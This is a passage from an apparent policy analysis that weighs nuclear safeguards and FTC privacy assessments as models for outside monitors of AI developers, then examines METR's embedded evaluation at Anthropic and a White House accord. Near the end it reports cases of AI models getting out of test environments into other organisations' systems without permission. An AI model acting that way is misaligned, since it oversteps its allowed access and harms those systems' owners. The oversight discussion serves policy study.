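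At some nuclear fuel factories, operators send production data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen days. Operators therefore commit to their figures before they know which days inspectors will check. This method would transfer well to an AI company. The developer could file a daily list of the accounts it had flagged and closed, and the monitor could later pick a day and compare that day's list with the underlying logs.

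### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These methods work only on material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, agency teams working with the UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) uncovered an extensive secret weapons program. Annual inspections of Iraq's declared facilities had detected almost none of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The accounts could look correct because undeclared uranium never enters them. A developer could mislead an AI monitor in the same way by showing it complete logs for one product and not mentioning another.

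The IAEA responded by trying to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, the standard text for supplementary agreements with states. A state that accepts it declares more, including its uranium mines, its research on making nuclear fuel and its trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, including undeclared ones. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, and laboratory analysis of microscopic particles on the cloths may show that someone handled uranium or plutonium at the site.

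Jailbreaks traded on public forums and reports from victims of cyberattacks could give a compliance monitor comparable evidence from outside the AI developer's records. The developer could not edit this evidence, but it would be incomplete because many attackers don't reveal which tools they used.

States can choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. The IAEA says it can give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material only if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*). It limits its annual findings accordingly. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which have narrower agreements, the 2024 finding covered only the material and facilities under safeguards (NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across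 190 states in 2024*). An AI monitor who had seen only a developer's chat application should likewise not certify the whole company.

### North Korea and special inspections

The standard agreement does give inspectors one way to look further, which is a special inspection. The agency can request one if it considers the state's information inadequate, including what it has learned on routine visits. A special inspection can involve extra visits, access to extra places, or both. But the agency has to consult the state first and needs its agreement for the additional access. Disagreements can go to arbitration. In urgent cases, the agency's board can call on the state to act without delay.

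North Korea tested this procedure in 1993. It had told the agency that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it had declared. In February the agency requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, where it suspected North Korea was storing waste that would reveal how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board declared it in breach of its agreement in April and referred the case to the UN Security Council, but the special inspection never took place.

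The technical side of safeguards worked well in North Korea, where inspectors analysed samples and caught a false declaration meant to deceive them. But the agency could not enforce its request for access. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, lists North Korea's faulty declarations and refusal to cooperate among the events that led to the Additional Protocol. The protocol gave inspectors more places to visit, but a state can still refuse to let them in.

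### UNSCOM and American intelligence

Inspectors often need help from intelligence services. American satellite photographs, for example, helped the agency make its case about the two sites at Yongbyon. UNSCOM, which the Security Council created to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons, depended even more on governments, which lent it much of its staff and equipment.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 US officials acknowledged to American newspapers that intelligence officers had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. According to later reports, the United States had used equipment installed for the inspections to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling the commission's leaders. UNSCOM had good reason to eavesdrop, because Iraq was hiding weapons from it. But Iraq's military communications were also useful to the United States, which bombed the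 country in December 1998. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in after that bombing, and a year later the UN replaced the commission with a body that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

A monitor inside an AI company would have access to material that intelligence agencies might want, including foreigners' conversations and details of unpatched software flaws. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement forbids the inspecting agency to share what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except board members and staff who need it for their work. An AI monitor has to report misuse to a government, so it couldn't adopt that rule unchanged. Its agreement could list what it may report and to which office, and bar it from passing on anything else. Such a rule would not have prevented the secret interceptions in Iraq, which broke the terms on which Iraq had admitted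 the inspectors.

### A state's right to reject inspectors

Fear of spying is one reason states want a say in who inspects them. Under the standard agreement, the agency sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted. In either case, it doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the board.

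A state can easily abuse its right to reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group in Iran, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed this, but the agency lost people who knew the plants.

An AI developer could fairly object to some of a monitor's staff, such as someone who recently worked for a competitor. An agreement could let the developer object within a fixed time, require it to give reasons and leave the decision to someone else. ZTE has less protection than this against an unsuitable coordinator, while Iran clearly has too much power over its inspectors.

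### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. That November, Grossi said inspectors had returned and visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. War broke out again on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit once more (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By June the agency called itself "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in a confidential report (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). In the quarter before the agency's November board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

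The agency's main worry is a stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not been able to do so since the June 2025 strikes. They also don't know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. They were due to make their first visit there on the day the strikes began.

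Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again (Associated Press (2026), *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*). It also worried about leaks, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. After UNSCOM, that fear is hard to dismiss entirely. The United States is also active on the agency's board, which adopted a US-sponsored text on June 10, as Iran's ambassador noted (Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

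Iran's position is weak under the standard agreement. A state can limit access in "unusual circumstances", and a war surely counts, but the state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. Iran has postponed that discussion until the threats end. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give access, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany said in November that no technical obstacle remained.

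Iran had already reduced what inspectors could see. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with other powers, and stopped in February 2021 after almost three years of renewed American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The inspectors lost access because of sanctions they had done nothing to cause. An AI developer might likewise stop cooperating with a monitor if the government used the release condition as political leverage.

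Under the standard agreement, the agency's board can report a state such as Iran to the Security Council if it finds that inspectors are "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. The agency does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb. A similar clause would be valuable in an AI agreement, because a developer that had destroyed its logs could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody had found misuse.

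### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Nuclear accounting works because matter is conserved. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant has 8 kg less, even if its scales are too inaccurate to show it. An AI model, by contrast, is unchanged after helping someone attack a hospital's computers. If a developer reports finding 40 cases of misuse in a month, a monitor can't calculate how many the developer missed, because the total is unknown.

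A monitor could still check that the number of requests balances. Every request that reaches the developer's servers should end as an answer, a refusal or an error, and the total should match the stored records. A shortfall would suggest that some logs were missing or that some traffic bypassed the system. But the totals would still match if the classifier had passed a dangerous conversation as harmless. To estimate how often this happens, a monitor needs other methods, such as planted test cases.

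Model weights resemble plutonium in that the developer has to guard them and a thief could do great harm with them. But a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards have a closer equivalent in records of who opened the files and how much data left the building.

Nuclear inspectors know roughly how much material makes a bomb. There is no such figure for AI misuse, since one working exploit could do more damage than thousands of clumsy phishing emails. Nuclear inspection schedules don't suit AI either. A state needs at least a week to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, whereas an attacker can run malicious code minutes after a model writes it. Monthly visits could show whether a developer was meeting its obligations, but they would come too late to stop most attacks.

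A nuclear inspector who doubts a measurement can weigh the container again, but a monitor who rereads a conversation about a software flaw may still not be able to tell whether the user wanted to fix the flaw or exploit it. The agreement would therefore have to define misuse by what the user asked for and what the model supplied, with intent counting only where there is evidence of it.

An AI monitor would be in a stronger position than the agency in one respect. The agency can't force a sovereign state to open a building, and North Korea and Iran both kept inspectors out of the places that mattered most. A developer operates under its government's laws and may need that government's permission to keep selling its model. If the release condition required access for the monitor, a developer that refused could lose that permission.

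## Privacy assessors at Facebook and Twitter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, uses outside assessors to check how Facebook and Twitter handle personal data. An assessor does a compliance monitor's job, but the company hires and pays the assessor. When the FTC accuses a company of deceiving its users, the company settles by accepting a consent order, usually without admitting the charges. The order typically lasts 20 years and requires a privacy or security program, on which an assessor reports every two years. If the company breaks the order, the government can sue for a civil penalty.

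The company pays its assessor, so the arrangement costs the government very little. The Daily Herald quoted William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner of the FTC, as saying that the country had "been trying to do it on the cheap". The FTC is supposed to approve the assessor and oversee its work, but experiments suggest that auditors report more leniently on companies that pay them.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

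In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that included misleading users about what outside apps could see. The final order, issued in 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it opened users' data to third parties or what it did to verify those parties' privacy protections, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The first privacy assessment was due in April 2013, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to conduct it.

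PwC's third assessment, covering February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017, found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Yet the developer of a quiz app had collected data on millions of Facebook users and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook discovered the sale in 2015 (Nextgov, *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, 2018). EPIC (2018) put the number of people affected at 87 million.

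Facebook's executives learned of the sale in December 2015, according to CBS News, and did not tell the affected users at the time. They therefore knew about it for more than half of the period PwC was assessing. It is unclear whether they told PwC. The public version of the assessment doesn't settle this, because more than half of its 54 pages are fully redacted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018).

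### Why PwC's assessment missed it

The 2012 order required an opinion on whether Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance, but didn't require the assessor to trace where users' data had gone. Facebook had let apps collect data about the friends of people who installed them, so the quiz app could gather most of its data without hacking. The developer then broke Facebook's rules by selling the data, but the sale took place outside Facebook's systems. An assessor could have confirmed that Facebook banned such sales and had a process for reviewing apps without learning that this developer had ignored the ban.

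PwC's report was an opinion on a written assertion by Facebook's management that the company's privacy program was in place and working. Accountants often work this way, and they test some of the evidence. But management describes the controls first, so the assessor can easily overlook a risk that management has left out.

Random checks would not have helped much. If, for illustration, Facebook had 50,000 active apps and PwC had closely examined 500 chosen at random, PwC would have had a 1% chance of picking the quiz app, and would still have had to discover the sale. Facebook could simply have told PwC about it. A monitor at an AI company would be in the same position if the developer knew of a serious jailbreak and didn't disclose it.

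Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and one dishonest developer doesn't prove that the controls were bad in general, but PwC's next assessment makes its 2017 opinion look worse. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC told Facebook in June 2019 that it could not complete the work, but would otherwise have found the controls "not operating with sufficient effectiveness". The controls may have deteriorated, but it seems more likely that PwC examined them more closely because privacy groups had attacked its 2017 opinion and the FTC was investigating Facebook.

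### The 2019 changes

Facebook settled that investigation in July 2019 by agreeing to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor now has to gather facts and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook still nominates and pays the assessor, but the FTC can reject the nominee or later remove the assessor. The assessor also reports every quarter to a privacy committee of independent directors.

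The change most relevant to Cambridge Analytica requires Facebook to send a report to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users. If that rule had applied in December 2015, PwC should have known about the sale by the end of January 2016, over a year before the assessment period closed. Independent testing is also an improvement, but an assessor would still find it hard to detect a sale between two outside companies.

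### Twitter's orders

The FTC issued its first order against Twitter in 2011, after hackers gained access to users' private information. The order required a security program and an outside assessment of it every two years. The government later alleged that from May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter used phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security to help target advertisements, without telling them. Twitter disclosed this itself in October 2019. Because the assessments covered the security program and the advertising use involved no break-in, even a careful assessor might have considered the advertising system outside the assignment.

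Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 and accepted a new order, which runs to 2042. Two FTC commissioners traced its combination of privacy and security programs to the 2019 Facebook case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023) sets out the assessor's duties. The assessor must:

- determine whether Twitter has put the program in place and kept it up;
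- judge how effectively Twitter has done so;
- identify gaps, weaknesses and material noncompliance;
- report what has happened to weaknesses found earlier;
- list the evidence and explain why it was sufficient.

The assessor must also certify that it did not rely primarily on what management said.

Twitter hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) in July 2022. The first assessment was due a year later, on July 25, 2023.

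### Why EY resigned

Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and laid off about half its staff on November 4. The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer all resigned within days. According to the US Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023), former executives testified that about half the controls in the security program and 37% of those in the privacy program had nobody in charge.

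EY had arranged to start work on site in January 2023. In December Twitter said it didn't have the resources to help, and it gave the same answer when EY asked again at least once a week. EY's main contact changed six times in two months. In February Twitter offered a start date of March 15, which EY thought left too little time to test everything the order required. EY also needed a letter from a manager confirming that Twitter had described its program truthfully, and wondered whether anyone was left who could sign one. Even under the stricter rules, then, the assessor still relied partly on management's word. EY resigned on February 27.

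### The dispute over the FTC's meetings with EY

David Roque, the EY partner on the job, testified that before the work had started he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome". He described two meetings with FTC staff. In December 2022 they said they expected a report on time, which surprised him given the turmoil at Twitter. In January 2023 they gave EY a list of the types of tests they expected, and said they would be surprised if the report found no problems in certain areas and would follow up to ask why. When an FTC lawyer asked him to confirm that nobody had told EY to reach a particular conclusion, Roque replied that there had been suggestions about the expected outcome.

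In July 2023 Twitter, by then called X Corp., asked the federal court to end or change the settlement and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. It accused the agency of bullying the company's assessor and harassing Musk. By its count, the FTC had sent three demand letters in the five months before Musk took over and 17 since, which contained more than 200 demands.

The government replied that the questions followed the layoffs and resignations. FTC staff already knew from the company's own information that controls had no owners, so they had good reason to expect a report to mention gaps. The order didn't forbid them to talk to the assessor, and courts have accepted private conversations between monitors and the parties in other cases. Roque agreed that all the conversations had been about making sure the program worked. He also said he had little experience with government regulators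 and had never done an assessment like this one. He said he resigned because of the delays and departures at Twitter.

The list of tests looks like ordinary oversight, and the PwC assessment might have gone better if the FTC had insisted on close checks of app developers. The remark about being surprised is more of a problem, even though the expectation behind it was well founded, because an assessor who knows that a clean report will bring difficult questions from the agency has a reason to find something wrong. But EY felt pressure from both sides, since Roque also worried that a bad report might upset the company. EY never produced one, so there is no finding that the FTC could have distorted.

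The FTC's letter of December 13, 2022 is stronger evidence of political pressure. Musk had invited journalists to examine Twitter's internal records, and they had published articles accusing the government and Twitter's former managers of suppressing opinions. The FTC told the company to identify every journalist with access to its internal communications or files and to explain why it had given them access. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify* (2026) calls this an attempt at intimidation. There was a real privacy concern, because former employees testified that Musk had wanted to give a journalist full access to Twitter's systems and that security staff had stepped in to limit it. It is unclear how much of this the FTC knew when it wrote the letter. The agency needed to find out what user data the journalists could reach, but it is hard to see why it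 needed to know the purpose of their work.

### The ruling and the two orders today

In November 2023 Judge Thomas Hixson refused X's requests, according to Insurance Journal's *X Corp. Loses Fight to End FTC Privacy Oversight* (2023). X's continuing duties came from the FTC's own order, which the court had no power to lift, so the company would have to ask the FTC first. Because the ruling rested on that ground, it leaves open whether FTC staff had pressed EY too hard.

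In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel the order or let it expire at the end of the year. The consultancy FTI, which replaced EY, has completed two assessments. X says the more recent one, covering May 2023 to May 2025, found no material noncompliance. This is the best argument in the petition, though the public version hides much of what FTI wrote. PwC's opinion of Facebook was also favourable, but FTI worked under stricter rules about evidence. X puts the cost of complying with the order at nearly $17 million, or about $4 million a year.

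X also argues that new owners and managers have made it a different company, and that a future government could use the order to punish it for the opinions it hosts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) supported the second point, and 12 states led by Iowa backed the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Privacy groups opposed the petition. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that any offender could escape an order by changing its name. X changed much more than its name, so the objection is a little unfair, but the upheaval under its new owner also alarmed the FTC.

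The FTC (2026) took public comments until July 2 and had not announced a decision by early December. Whatever it decides will look political, because in June the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' independence from the president (Law360, *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*). A California state agency, BCSA (2026), warned that releasing X would look like a politically motivated pardon.

Facebook's order also remains in force, and in May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of continuing to break it. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. X had been told in California to go to the FTC. An agreement with an AI developer could avoid years of argument by stating who may change it.

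### Two opposite complaints

Critics said that PwC was too lenient with Facebook, while X said that the FTC had tried to turn EY against it. Both firms worked under the same basic arrangement, in which the company hires an assessor and the FTC approves the choice. The 2019 reforms made the assessor less dependent on management and gave the FTC more control over who the assessor is. The reforms were a sensible response to Cambridge Analytica, but an assessor whom the agency can remove has more reason to try to please it.

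The Twitter order didn't say how FTC staff should communicate with the assessor, EY. Staff could have sent EY a written list of their tests, with a reason for each, and copied the company. The FTC would still have got the checks it wanted, and a court would have had a better record than one partner's memory of two meetings.

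## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR much the same access as its own employees. No AI developer has accepted anything closer to a compliance monitor. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it avoids the most obvious weakness of PwC's role at Facebook. But PwC worked under an order that the FTC could enforce, whereas Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can end the arrangement.

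### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the plan in an essay published in September. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, Amodei asked every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models' alignment, meaning whether they do what their developers intend. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other companies.

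Under the October terms, METR's team has company hardware and office space. It can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*), which can remove some of the evidence for a conclusion that a model is dangerous.

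Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators see this material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A team working on Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices depends on the company to some extent, as any resident inspector would. Nuclear inspectors reduce this dependence by installing their own seals and cameras.

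Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners fits the evaluators' daily work, since someone on site can watch managers make a decision and question them about it, while an auditor who comes later sees only the records. The comparison doesn't fit the reporting, because a bank has no right to redact what an examiner tells the regulator.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access matters, but so do an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests. Her warning is fair, because six people could read internal documents for a year without producing a measurement that anyone else could check.

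According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work, an average of at least $200 million a year. METR is much smaller, and its *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments from donors in the six months to August 2026. Accenture can therefore supply far more people, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has more to lose from a finding that frightens customers.

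Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Monitorship agreements have had to cover these matters for decades, so AI companies could borrow some of their terms.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four are METR; Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction, because a warning is of little use once the company has replaced the model.

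### METR's November assessment

On November 5, METR published the results of its first long stay at Anthropic. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems, and a company whose models help build better models might have less time to notice a problem.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for), which it used mostly to analyse data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building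 AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of this work also took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so the assessment is an imperfect test of the October arrangement.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

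When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had mattered in late 2025.

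Most of this uncertainty did not reach the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the doubling figure to "an independent monitoring group". That group, METR, was not acting as a compliance monitor, because Anthropic had no obligation to improve its models at any particular speed.

METR checked one of Anthropic's public claims. In an August report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above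 two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence left readers more certain than the company was, although it was not false and the company had some reason to think the real figure was lower. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out, which is the best evidence so far that employee-like access is useful. A monitor could check a developer's public claims about misuse in the same way.

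In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was more concerned than Anthropic that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

### The redactions

Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence under its right to redact non-public information. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

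This reason is believable for an assessment of how Anthropic speeds up its research, since a competitor could copy whatever worked. But Anthropic decided what to remove, and it could give the same reason for removing embarrassing material. By contrast, if Binance withholds documents from its monitor and the two can't agree, Binance has to explain to FinCEN in writing.

METR used its right to tell readers about the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

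The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the hidden evidence had clearly pointed one way, but outsiders lose more by having only one group's interpretation when experts could reasonably disagree.

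It is unclear how this fits the October terms, which, according to press reports, allow redaction only of certain sensitive findings. The assessment began in August and may have run under older, looser terms, or the category of sensitive findings may be broad in practice. METR's next assessment of Anthropic should help show which explanation is right, if METR again reports how much the company removed.

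Competition would be a weaker excuse for hiding the results of a misuse review, because a rival can't build a better model by learning how many accounts Anthropic closed last month or how long it took to investigate a jailbreak. A developer would still have good reason to hide the jailbreaks that work.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges answered with an unqualified no in mid-September, before the six evaluators' access was public. The most serious objection was based on METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in the same research center as some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw, and that METR would probably fail the same test.

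METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models, and METR found that the survey's small sample and framing made it weak evidence. In November, METR disputed how Anthropic had presented its own figures. These examples don't prove that METR is independent, because people can criticise a friend's arguments and still hesitate to accuse the friend of lying. A compliance monitor sometimes has to make that accusation. ZTE's officials, for example, said they had disciplined employees when they hadn't.

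Gyges also thought METR was too small. METR had told reporters that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic had thousands of employees and millions of users. The November assessment took only about half a year of one person's time. But six people may be enough for a defined task. If all six worked full time, they would supply about 1,500 working days a year, compared with the roughly 2,100 days that nuclear inspectors could spend at the large plutonium plant in the earlier example. ZTE's coordinator was also expected to have a staff of at least six. Six people would seem far less adequate if METR had to check every safety commitment Anthropic has made as well as do its own research.

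The financial objections are weaker. Gyges pointed out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. METR has raised enough money that it could probably buy at least some of these tokens itself, though losing the donated ones would hurt. Gyges also traced METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. A program at the research organisation RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded, gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but conceded that this could not be proved.

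METR's published policies address some of this. It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It can't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. On October 14 it published its approach to risk assessment, under which it had the right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions. These rules let readers judge METR's work more critically, but they don't remove the friendships. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results, which would be a sensible next step.

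METR's policies don't address Gyges' remaining complaint, that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. If METR published something damaging, Anthropic could replace it with another evaluator. This would hurt Anthropic's reputation, because its chief executive has publicly said that embedded evaluators are essential, and journalists would ask why METR had left. A small, gradual loss of access might escape public attention and so do less damage. METR's staff could also soften a criticism without being asked, because they wanted to be there for the next assessment. Gyges thought Anthropic should at least have signed a legal agreement that gave a real auditor enforceable powers.

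### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. As Mascellino describes it, the accord asks a company that trains and deploys leading models to set up four layers of control:

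- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls, "monitoring and detection" work as intended, and whether the company fixes what the team finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
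- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure problems are fixed.

The outside auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord vaguely mentions possible future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was just "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

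The original text set no dates, but the White House published some in early December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

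Under this schedule, each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. The company also writes those standards, much as Facebook's management described the controls that PwC assessed, so a company with low standards could pass easily. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so all six companies could meet the December deadline just by signing contracts.

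The deadlines still make the accord slightly more useful, because anyone can ask in January whether each company has an auditor and who it is, which was impossible when the promise had no date. Anthropic may argue that it has already complied, since it mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access and the accord allows an "evaluator" in place of an auditor. If the White House accepts that argument, a company could satisfy the accord with an unpaid nonprofit whose access it can withdraw.

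### Do these arrangements cover misuse by users?

None of these arrangements clearly gives an outsider the job of checking whether a developer catches people who misuse its models.

| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | Closest it comes to misuse by users |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mainly the risk that developers lose control of AI | Tests of the systems that watch Anthropic's own AI agents |
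| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Tests of model safeguards |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever scope OpenAI agrees with each | Depends on the scope |
| Auditors under the accord | Whether the company's controls work | Controls for cyber, biological and chemical risks after release |

The omission arose because the companies signed the accord after a run of incidents in which AI models had misbehaved. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Nobody had asked the models to attack anyone. Outside evaluators therefore focused on the problem that was in the news, while the government's complaint in June had been about what users could get Claude Fable 5 to do.

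Accenture comes closest, because model safeguards include classifiers, and it could attack these and report how often they fail. Such tests would be useful, but they would largely repeat the government's tests of Fable 5 and, like those, would not cover what Anthropic does about attacks that get past the classifiers.

A broad reading of the accord could extend it to misuse by customers. The accord requires its internal team to check "detection", and it requires controls to work after release, when the public is using the model. An auditor could reasonably decide that this includes finding a customer who is using the model to write malware, but a company could just as reasonably answer that the text is about monitoring models and never mentions monitoring customers. With no regulator to settle the disagreement, the company would probably prevail because it hires the auditor.

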